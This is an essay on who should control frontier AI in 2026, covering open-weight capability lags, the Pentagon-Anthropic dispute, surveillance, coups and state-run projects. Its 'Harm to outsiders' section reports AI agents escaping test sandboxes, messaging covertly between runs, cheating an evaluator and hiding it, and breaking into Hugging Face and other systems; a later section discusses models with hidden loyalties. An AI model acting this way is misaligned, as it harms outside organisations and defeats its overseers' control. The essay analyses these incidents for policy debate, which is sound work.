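AISI found a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. AISI gives the second comparison less weight because it comes from fewer tests. Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, and in October Epoch AI put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

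Open models lag closed ones by only a short time, partly because their developers can distil closed models, though these developers are also good at building models themselves.

### An example: a capability withheld on 1 January

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January that can find a kind of software flaw no earlier model could find, and decides it is too dangerous to release. If open models trail by four months, anyone will be able to download a model with the same ability from about 1 May. If they trail by seven months, the date is about 1 August. Withholding the model therefore delays public access to this ability by four to seven months.

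The calculation assumes that the new model improves on earlier ones by a typical amount. The researchers measured their lags from the release dates of closed models, most of which improved fairly steadily. If the withheld model is three months ahead of that trend, the dates move to August and November. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how quickly open models will match the unusually large jumps it saw in April 2026 from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The example is probably least accurate for models that make such jumps, which are the ones a developer is most likely to withhold.

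It also assumes that the particular ability spreads at the same rate as the average score. Kimi K3's results show how wrong this can be. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts on real browser flaws, while the most capable closed models succeeded about 20 times. It did better on a simulated company network, where it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. An attacker who could make ten such attempts unnoticed would have about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Repetition can therefore make up for a weaker model when attacking a network like this one, but it does little for the browser exploits.

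Finally, somebody has to publish the weights. The leading open models come mostly from Chinese companies, which tend to publish their weights "for now, at least", according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Alibaba already sells some of its Qwen models without publishing them. China's government might restrict releases, and a shortage of chips might slow the next models. DeepSeek's chief executive told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's latest chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000.

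The delay could also be shorter than in the example. It would fall to almost nothing if someone stole the weights and published them, or if an open developer made the same advance at the same time.

Mythos Preview offers a rough test of the simple calculation. Anthropic withheld it from the public in April 2026, so an open equivalent would be expected between August and November. That summer, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* that no open model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. By late October, Epoch AI had found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. But GLM-5.3 worked from security fixes that were already public, which is much easier than finding an unknown flaw.

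In November the evaluation company Vals found a smaller gap in a test on simulated networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a restricted OpenAI model met about 81 per cent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent. In the harder of the two scenarios, the OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. So the prediction looks roughly right for breaking into simulated networks but too early for finding and exploiting unknown flaws.

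### What a few months are worth

A delay helps if defenders use it. According to a summary in Mediafax, a paper studied 13 large American companies that received Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Each had been disclosing about 29 software flaws a month. That number rose by roughly 120 per cent relative to Chinese technology companies, which had no access, but by only about 40 per cent relative to 26 large companies outside China.

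If the smaller figure is right, each company disclosed about 12 extra flaws a month. At that rate, the 13 companies together would disclose about 600 extra flaws over four months and about 1,050 over seven. This is a real benefit, though Anthropic chose the companies. A disclosed flaw can also remain dangerous until users install the fix, which might take a hospital with old equipment more than seven months.

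A delay is less useful when defenders can't do anything comparable with the time. If a model could help someone make a new pathogen, four months would hardly be enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

### The case for openness

Open weights can't be recalled, which makes them dangerous but also dependable. When the Commerce Department's letter took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, every customer lost access at once. A company running a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 would have been unaffected. No single company or government can switch off a model that thousands of people already have, so users are protected from export orders and from developers that go bankrupt or change their terms.

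*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a state that holds the weights can use the model without depending on a supplier's policy. The Pentagon could have avoided its dispute with Anthropic this way if an open model had been good enough. Grogan thinks open models have already reached the frontier, but measured lags suggest that a government relying on them would be several months behind. Independence is probably worth that lag for office work, but a military facing an opponent with newer models might not accept it.

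Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models to smaller countries as one hedge among several, but warn that this hedge is more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A country can keep a model it has downloaded, but it can't make a foreign company publish the next one. The downloaded model will gradually fall behind newer ones, and the country still needs chips to run it.

Openness can help defenders too. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face used an open GLM model to investigate the attack. It chose an open model because the guardrails on commercial models usually block the questions an investigator has to ask, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence developed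 against one attack can protect many other organisations.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a sceptical reply from Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' safety practices. He says that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Most organisations that criminals target also lack skilled engineers like those at Hugging Face, who could use an open model during an attack.

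## Are the stakes too high to leave control to the companies?

Whether developers can keep control of their models is a separate question from whether they should. Many people in government and the technology industry think they shouldn't, for reasons of national security, democracy or harm to outsiders. Others think the question doesn't matter because governments will take over anyway. These arguments support different conclusions, though people often treat them as one. For example, a good argument for a law that binds every developer may not justify the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its limits.

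### National security

The security argument goes roughly like this:

1. Frontier AI is becoming powerful enough to decide wars.
2. A developer that can forbid lawful military uses of its model has a veto over national defence.
3. No country can leave such a veto with a private company.
4. Therefore, the government must be able to overrule the developer.

The Pentagon and the America First Policy Institute both argue roughly that the stakes are too high to leave control to the companies. The institute's chief legal officer said that in national defence, operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure" (O'Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

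Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, made a harsher version of the argument in March 2026. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from Amodei's remark that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson reasoned that if AI matters that much, a company that builds it and insists on its own terms is creating a power that could rival the US military, which no government would tolerate. He thought that either Anthropic would accept a subservient position, or the government would destroy the company or remove Amodei.

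Amodei's comparison does put Anthropic in an awkward position. A company can't easily treat AI as a nuclear weapon when it lobbies for chip controls and as ordinary software when it negotiates a contract. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a Trump-aligned think tank cited Anthropic's warnings about frontier models in support of the Pentagon. But Thompson accepts that current models don't rival the US military. The comparison is also a reason for caution, since the danger of nuclear weapons is why the United States puts locks on them.

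Anthropic may never have had a veto. A veto would have let the company stop an operation, while refusing to sell Claude only stops the military from using Claude in it. In March, Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, The Daily Beast reported. In 2018, Google similarly declined to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The programme continued without Google, and NATO later bought a Maven system of its own.

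The security argument is stronger when the military can't easily replace a supplier. Thayer objects to a company that becomes embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". If a headquarters has built its planning around one model, losing it during a war could get people killed. But the headquarters could protect itself by keeping a second model ready. Wei and Shu, who worry about suppliers' power as much as Thayer does, recommend this instead of compelling companies. In their design, the military owns the software that assigns tasks, applies the rules and records decisions, and can swap one company's model for another's.

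Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, gave a different reason in a CNBC interview on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that weapons makers are the Pentagon's supply chain, so a company they can't use is a risk to that supply chain. The limits he described are much wider than the two that ended the negotiations, so he may have been thinking of Anthropic's standard terms. By his reasoning, any company that refuses to work on weapons would be a supply chain risk, even if no weapon depends on its products.

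Neither of Thompson's outcomes had happened by late November. Anthropic had kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon as a customer, and its shares had gone on sale at a valuation of almost $2 trillion with Amodei still in charge. Thompson also thinks that many companies will inevitably build powerful models, and that this is safer than leaving AI to a few. If he is right, no single developer will have the power he fears, which also weakens his argument.

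### Nuclear and aerospace contractors

Private companies have built America's most dangerous weapons since the 1940s without a say over targets. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant, which made plutonium for the atomic bomb, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. DuPont managed the engineering, while the government owned the plant and the plutonium and decided what to do with the bomb. DuPont kept the right to leave, and in 1946 it handed the plant to General Electric.

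Thompson himself thinks the nuclear comparison is imperfect, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Officials can track and intercept plutonium, but not a file of weights. The Manhattan Project also began as a government programme, so the government could set DuPont's terms before there was anything to sell. With Claude, the government became a customer after private investors had paid for the model.

Aerospace contractors have kept a little more control than DuPont did. Lockheed Martin doesn't decide where the US military flies the F-35 fighter, and it needs the government's permission to sell the aircraft abroad. But it kept much of the F-35's technical data, so the military depends on it for many repairs. Anthropic's position with Claude Gov was nearly the reverse, because it set limits on use but had no access to the running copy.

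The F-35 is also a poor comparison because Lockheed Martin built it for governments, its only customers. Governments aren't the main customers of technology companies, as Stratechery has pointed out, so an AI developer can afford to lose a military contract that an aircraft maker could not. The Pentagon can also specify what a fighter must do and test whether it does. In July, Justice Department lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them in the same way, according to WNYC's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. That opacity gives the Pentagon more reason to worry about hidden refusals, and equally good reason to worry about hidden mistakes, which was Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons.

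Satellite internet is a closer precedent. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The company's refusal blocked the attack, and Ukraine had no comparable service to switch to. In 2023 The New York Times reported that the Pentagon had bought several hundred terminals for Ukraine under a deal that let the Pentagon decide where they would work.

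### Democratic legitimacy

The argument from legitimacy would apply even if AI had little effect on who wins wars:

1. Elected leaders, or people who answer to them, should decide questions of surveillance and war.
2. Voters can't remove the executives of an AI company.
3. Executives who limit the military's use of a model are deciding such questions.
4. Therefore, companies should not set these limits.

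Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asked in a post quoted by Stratechery whether the military should be "regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives". Luckey has an interest in the answer because he sells autonomous weapons, but the question is fair even if Amodei has good judgement. The judges who ruled against Anthropic in September had "no reason to doubt" its "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the next chief executive might have worse intentions, and voters couldn't remove that person either.

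However, a company that limits its own product doesn't decide what the government may do. Since 2016, Pfizer has refused to let American prisons use its drugs in executions, which are lawful in many states. Those states can still pass death sentences and look for other drugs or methods, and few people would say that Pfizer controls the criminal justice system. Anthropic's limits likewise leave the decision to the government as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers. If every capable developer adopted the same ban, though, a handful of executives would in effect have made national policy, and Luckey's objection would be much more serious.

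The Pentagon's alternative also has little democratic basis. Hegseth introduced the "any lawful use" policy by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* quotes another instruction from the memorandum, to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". No legislature made that large judgement about acceptable danger. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their agreement in private, without congressional oversight, so anyone who objects to Anthropic's limits on democratic grounds should also object to OpenAI's.

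Thompson accepts that AI makes surveillance much easier, and thinks the answer is new laws and stronger oversight. Rosen likewise thinks contracts are no substitute for public rules. But the need for public rules doesn't justify removing a company's safeguards before those rules exist. If Anthropic had deleted its ban on mass surveillance in February, the Pentagon would have gained some freedom to conduct it without Congress gaining any power over it.

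Congress may also be slow to act. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. He points out that in four years, AI models went from barely managing a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But a legislature's inaction is sometimes deliberate. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect, but it never became law. A company that fills such a gap in the law with its own rule may be overriding a political choice.

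American elections give foreigners no say in how the US government uses AI. Rosen notes that neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon prohibits mass surveillance of foreigners. A German whose messages an American agency reads can't vote out the president or Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei.

### Harm to outsiders

The argument from external harm is about incentives:

1. When a model harms outsiders, its developer pays only part of the cost.
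2. A company spends no more on a precaution than it expects the precaution to save the company itself.
3. Therefore, developers take too little care unless someone makes them take more.

Suppose $50 million of extra testing would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The testing would save society $100 million on average, so it is worth doing. But the developer might expect to pay only a tenth of the damage, because the victims can't trace the rest to its model or because a court blames the criminal who used it. The testing would then save the developer only $10 million on average, so a company that cares only about profit won't do it.

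Economists use the same reasoning to justify rules on pollution. In AI, people inside the companies have made some of the bleakest statements about the risk to everyone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether its models are safe, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said the company has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe.

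Companies have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputations and their fear of the government. The evidence from 2026 concerns whether the companies' own agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, obey them, rather than who may use the models. It is still relevant to whether the public can trust developers to police themselves.

Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and exchanged messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. This account comes from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly, as summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, who add that no human directed the individual steps. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the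 July attack on Hugging Face and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined it.

OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out. At one point the agents lost their message board when OpenAI rebuilt a service they relied on, but they had a replacement within days of the tests restarting.

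OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had reached the internet from another company's test environment and broken into real organisations' systems. Some of these tests dated back to April. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. Reuters lists Meta as a third developer whose models accessed, or tried to access, outside systems during tests.

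The companies then took expensive precautions. OpenAI paused some training, isolated its research systems more strictly, and began monitoring everything Astra does, including its written reasoning. It now also requires an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended, before more staff can use a new model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes the company as saying that this work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

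So the companies aren't as careless as the simple argument implies. But OpenAI took most of these precautions only after its agents had harmed another company, and the precautions didn't prevent the September breach that made OpenAI pause again.

This record supports regulation. A rule requiring developers to investigate unexplained traffic within days would have made OpenAI's engineers look harder in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Making developers pay for the damage would also give them more reason to look. Either rule would affect companies that care less about their reputations than OpenAI does.

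The incident is weaker evidence that governments should run AI laboratories themselves. A government laboratory would need the same kinds of tests and probably hire many of the same engineers. A government doesn't have to make a profit, but changing the owner wouldn't fix a badly isolated test environment, and a secret programme might be slower to warn its victims. The UN panel also warned that stopping this incident gives no assurance that humans can keep control of more capable systems, which is a concern for public and private laboratories alike.

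### The companies' calls for rules

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step, giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Amodei was less hopeful about the rest, writing that democracies feel they must keep their lead over China and that strong global agreements are unlikely. Each developer therefore still faces the problem in the race model that slowing down alone may just help its rivals.

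OpenAI had already gone further in calling for legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, urged Congress on 9 September to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. OpenAI's proposals include common tests, independent assessments, stronger security and reports of serious incidents. Lehane conceded that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" and argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had previously declined to support.

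One of OpenAI's proposals would have applied to the July break-in. It would require a developer to notify the victim promptly in writing if its model gets past another organisation's security without permission and accesses or damages its protected systems. But a developer can't report an attack it hasn't noticed, and Hugging Face knew about this one before OpenAI did. OpenAI has therefore asked California to require monitoring during training and testing too. The state's existing law, SB 53, mostly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

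Many people suspect that such rules would protect the companies asking for them. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that extra staff, technology and internal reviews would cost smaller developers more than they could easily afford, creating a "moat" around established ones. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 while lobbying against SB 53, warning that early-stage companies often can't absorb costs that large ones can. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares when OpenAI changed its position, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and asking for stricter rules after an embarrassing accident might reassure investors.

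Lehane replies that the rules should cover only the few well-resourced laboratories at the frontier, not start-ups or researchers far behind it. Lawfare notes that Amodei has also repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies. SB 53's main duties already apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

A threshold protects a five-person start-up but not a company that has just crossed it. Suppose the required monitoring costs $100 million a year. That would be 20 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, and about 0.15 per cent for one earning $65 billion. The cost would probably be lower for a company that trains fewer models, but some of it would be the same for every company. The rules could therefore help OpenAI and Anthropic against the rivals most likely to catch up with them.

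That is a reason to examine each rule closely, not to assume that none is needed. Kimura himself said that stronger protections might be necessary as well as useful to OpenAI. OpenAI also supported national rules before the attack on Hugging Face, in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June. The notification rule seems unlikely to shut out smaller competitors, because it costs a developer very little unless its models break into someone else's systems. Rules so expensive that only a giant company could comply deserve more suspicion.

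Thompson (2026) distrusts Amodei's proposal for another reason. In *Pacing the Frontier, AI’s Digital Limits, AI Commissars*, he calls it unrealistic and "mostly geared to political control of AI". This seems to conflict with his complaint in March that Anthropic wouldn't submit to political control, but the two positions are compatible if he wants elected leaders to control what the military does with AI and doesn't want officials to decide how fast companies may improve it.

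### Is a government takeover inevitable?

Some people think these arguments matter little because the state will settle the question by force:

1. AI will eventually matter as much to national security as nuclear weapons do.
2. States don't leave anything that important in private hands.
3. Therefore, governments will take control of frontier AI, whatever the companies want.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this prediction in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the US government to start some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028, because he found it implausible that the government would let a San Francisco start-up build superintelligence. He thought the companies might work for the Pentagon, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than be nationalised.

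Events since then have partly supported him. The government threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, took two of its models off the market for 18 days, and began influencing which customers could use the most capable models. Few people would have expected all of that in 2024. But the government mostly used powers to threaten, block or exclude. By late November 2026 it had not taken over any company's weights, merged the laboratories or started directing their research. The dates he gave have not yet passed, so his prediction could still come true.

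The cost might make a full takeover less attractive. The Manhattan Project cost roughly $30 billion in today's money. According to an estimate by The Information, cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, though the spending will be spread over many years. A government that owned the laboratories would have to find the money itself or persuade private investors to keep paying. A government can get much of the control more cheaply by leaving the companies in private hands and telling them what they may release.

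Aschenbrenner's looser version, in which companies become something like defence contractors, is therefore more plausible than nationalisation. It is also harder to disprove, because almost any mixture of contracts, export orders and safety reviews could count as a national project. A stricter test would be whether officials decide which models a company trains and who holds the weights.

Even if the prediction is right, it doesn't follow that the state should take control, or that developers should give up their limits now.

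## What can go wrong when the state holds control?

A state can control frontier AI in several ways, with different dangers. It can oversee developers by law, under published rules that courts can apply. A president or minister can command a company directly, using powers the government already has. Or the state can own the models, so officials hold the weights and decide what to train. Almost all the evidence from 2026 concerns direct command. A few officials decided to exclude Anthropic from Pentagon work, and a few others took two Claude models offline for 18 days. The US government doesn't own a frontier laboratory, so arguments about ownership rest on theory and on the history of weapons programmes.

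### Ruling without people's cooperation

Anyone who seizes power illegally needs many other people to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The commander of the special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out and that he had not done so. Yoon denied giving the order. The lawmakers voted against martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours.

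Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove a check on those in power by doing the work of people who might refuse orders. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone who builds such systems could give them a hidden loyalty, and an army might then adopt them without knowing whom they would obey in a crisis. A small group could also keep the most capable models to itself and use them to plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone else could.

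Amodei shares much of this worry. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, lists autonomous weapon swarms, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda among the tools a government could use to oppress its citizens, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He wants democracies to use AI for defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

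In a later essay, Amodei proposed that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. This would be hard to build. No court could have ruled in the few hours that Yoon's troops were at the parliament, so a drone in their place would have needed training to recognise and refuse an unlawful order. The appeals court in Washington has accepted the Pentagon's fear of such refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier, so a developer might be designated a supply chain risk for building this protection into a military model.

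The best reply is that company leaders could seize power too. Davidson and his co-authors share this worry, and an executive or engineer at the company that trains a model is in the best position to give it a hidden loyalty. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as ranking AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments, because of the data centres and models they control.

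However, a company has no army, police or prosecutors. Its leaders would need the government to adopt their models, or an enormous technical lead over everyone else. A president already has the army and lacks only the models, which state ownership would provide.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from the organisation that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, adds that merging the laboratories would make this worse. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) With only one project, fewer outside experts would be able to spot a hidden loyalty. Without competitors, the project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones.

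Nobody has yet replaced an army or a civil service with AI, so this danger is still a prediction. It is greatest under state ownership. It is also serious under state command if a president can order a developer to remove its model's refusals. It is much smaller under a law that only lets a regulator test models and block their release, because the regulator would have no models of its own to use.

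### A lawful profile of everyone

Suppose a government agency buys a file of phone locations from a data broker. The file has no names, but one phone is at the same house in Phoenix every night and at a school every weekday. Property records show who owns the house, and the school's website lists her as a teacher. Her phone was at a mosque on most Fridays, at a cancer clinic twice, and at a protest in May. A second file, of web browsing records, shows that she has been reading about bankruptcy. A model then compares her public posts with those of an anonymous account that criticises the government, and finds the same phrases and the same complaints about the school in both.

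The agency now knows her religion, health, debts and politics, and which anonymous account is probably hers. It never needed a warrant.

If profiling one person took an analyst one working day, profiling all 260 million or so American adults would take about a million analysts a full year. No agency has that many. If a model could do it for ten cents a person, profiling everyone would cost about $26 million.

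The Pentagon already buys the kinds of records in this example. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which the free-speech group filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others in support of Anthropic, lists location, social media and browsing data among the Pentagon's purchases. The brief warns that a language model could use such data to infer people's beliefs and medical conditions and to identify anonymous speakers, on a scale hardly imaginable a few years ago.

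Limiting the government to "lawful use" doesn't prevent any of this. American privacy law mostly regulates how the government obtains records and sets few limits on what it may infer from records it already has. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to demand a person's long-term location history from a phone company. But in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling covered data it bought. The agency also doesn't need anyone's permission to combine the records, which is the most intrusive step.

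Even when the law sets limits, an agency may break them without outsiders noticing. FIRE and its co-signatories cite a surveillance court's finding that over several years the FBI repeatedly broke the rules on searching Americans' communications, including those of political donors. One of the court's judges admitted that he had trouble getting full accounts of surveillance programmes.

Mistakes would also be common. If every adult had one anonymous account and the model matched 1 per cent of those accounts to the wrong person, it would wrongly identify 2.6 million people. Most of them would never find out why an official had started asking about them.

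Governments have good reasons to analyse purchased data, such as finding a bomber's accomplices before they act. Private companies collect and sell the data, so they can build the same profiles. An advertiser can't arrest anyone, but it could sell the finished profile to an agency with that power.

A developer's ban is also a poor substitute for a law. It covers only that developer's models, and the agency could use an open-weight model instead. This danger is therefore a reason for more legal oversight, in this case of the government itself. Until Congress acts, though, a developer's refusal may be one of the few obstacles.

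### Punishing critics

Officials who can command a company can also use that power to punish it for what it says. Anthropic's supporters argue that this happened to Anthropic, and they cite officials' statements, such as Hegseth's wish for a "more patriotic" supplier. FIRE treats this as part of a wider pattern. In April 2026, for example, a court in Illinois found that officials had probably violated the First Amendment by pressuring companies to remove an app for reporting sightings of immigration officers. Companies that see others punished may decide to keep quiet.

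The civil-liberties groups also argue that Claude's design is a form of speech, so the government can't order Anthropic to change it. This argument is weaker against the Pentagon's February demand, which was for a contract clause, not a retrained model. If a developer's choice of safeguards is protected speech, a law that requires safeguards might also be unconstitutional. The groups' own brief cites a law review article suggesting that a rule about which principles a model must learn could be compelled speech. Laws that only require testing or incident reports would probably be easier to defend, because they don't dictate the model's answers.

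Orders without clear reasons or limits also harm companies that have said nothing. Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media about 90 minutes apart. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed by four technology trade groups, describes contractors spending weeks trying to work out from the posts whether they had to rebuild products that used Claude. The groups warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. Their members want easier terms from the government, so the groups are probably exaggerating somewhat, but contractors can't comply with an order without knowing what it covers.

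The best reply is that the courts reviewed these acts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the broadest measures within four weeks. The two courts later disagreed about retaliation, but both made the government give reasons that an independent judge could reject.

Court review works best for a company with enough money to wait for a ruling. Anthropic had billions of dollars in revenue and excellent lawyers, while a start-up that lost its main customers for four weeks might not survive. Some orders also end too soon for a court to rule on them, as the June export order did.

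Oversight by law can turn into command if the law is too vague. Congress passed the supply chain statutes and the export control act, and officials then used them in ways that surprised many lawyers. Amodei's proposed power to block models would cover only four risks (hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the others) and would include protection against political favouritism. A regulator with such a list could still be unfair, but it would find it harder to justify basing a decision on a company's public statements.

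### Discouraging safeguards

In October, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, told the Washington court that its ruling would discourage developers from building safeguards. MeriTalk quotes them as saying no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". The officials served under presidents of both parties, though the best known worked for Democrats.

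For example, suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from the Pentagon and its contractors, and is considering training its military model not to select a target unless a person has approved the attack. If the developer thinks this refusal would raise its chance of losing the business by 10 percentage points, the expected cost is $200 million a year. Most of the benefit would go to civilians and soldiers whom the model might otherwise have killed by mistake, and they don't pay the developer. A company that cared only about profit would leave the refusal out. Developers already have too little reason to protect outsiders, and the threat of a designation makes this worse.

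The officials also objected to the order of events, because Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, four days after announcing the result. They argued that the government should first identify a specific threat, consider the alternatives and write down its reasons. A developer could then at least learn which safeguards were a problem, and perhaps change one of them instead of avoiding them all.

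So far this deterrent effect is mostly a prediction. OpenAI says it kept control of its classifiers in its own Pentagon agreement, and both companies strengthened their safeguards later in the year. The Pentagon seems to tolerate some limits it has agreed to in advance. But outsiders wouldn't know if a developer had left a refusal out of a military model's training, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that developers aren't being deterred.

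In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic partly because Claude might refuse too many requests, and in June the Commerce Department acted because someone had got Claude to refuse too few. Both positions are defensible, since soldiers and the general public need different safeguards. But neither department had published a standard, so a developer had to guess how strict each one wanted its model to be.

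### One state-backed project or several private ones?

Some people want the United States and its allies to merge their frontier AI work into one project, run or closely supervised by the government. Researchers at Forethought compare this with keeping several projects. They think it is very unclear which is better, but their best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

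A single project would have no Western rivals, so it would be under less pressure to race and skip precautions. But competition improves safety in some ways. Companies look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to seem responsible, and try to win customers who want reliable products. Regulation could slow a race between private companies without merging them.

The effect on America's lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling all the West's chips might lengthen that lead, and a country that is a year ahead can spend six months on testing and still be ahead. However, China might respond by merging its own laboratories, and a large government project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

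The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. In the model, teams that know nothing about anyone's ability choose a safety level of s = µ/(en). If µ = 1, five private laboratories (n = 5) with an enmity (e) of 0.3 choose a safety level of about 0.67, so the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If two national projects replace them, and each considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster (e = 1), safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 per cent. If enmity only doubled, to 0.6, the chance would fall to 17 per cent. Going from five teams to two therefore makes the race safer only if enmity rises by a factor of less than 2.5.

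**Theft.** Merging companies into one project leaves fewer security systems that can fail. Suppose each of three companies has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing its weights to a foreign state. The chance that at least one loses them is about 27 per cent, while for a single project with the same defences it would be 10 per cent. But a foreign state would try much harder to steal from a project that held all the West's best work. If that extra effort raised the chance above 27 per cent, the merger would have made theft more likely.

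A state can also impose security measures that companies won't adopt on their own. Vetting every employee and isolating every computer slows research down, so a company that does this alone may fall behind its rivals. A government can make every company take these measures, or fund them. This is the best safety argument for state involvement, but it doesn't depend on having a single project. Forethought points out that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. Government secrecy can also fail. The Manhattan Project was one of the most closely guarded programmes in history, yet one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

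Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to discover mistakes. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant deliberately released radioactive iodine in a military experiment, and people living downwind did not learn of it until 1986. But the public learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face within days, and OpenAI's later disclosure led Anthropic to find similar cases of its own. A secret national project could have kept the same incident classified, and it would have had no competitor to learn from the incident.

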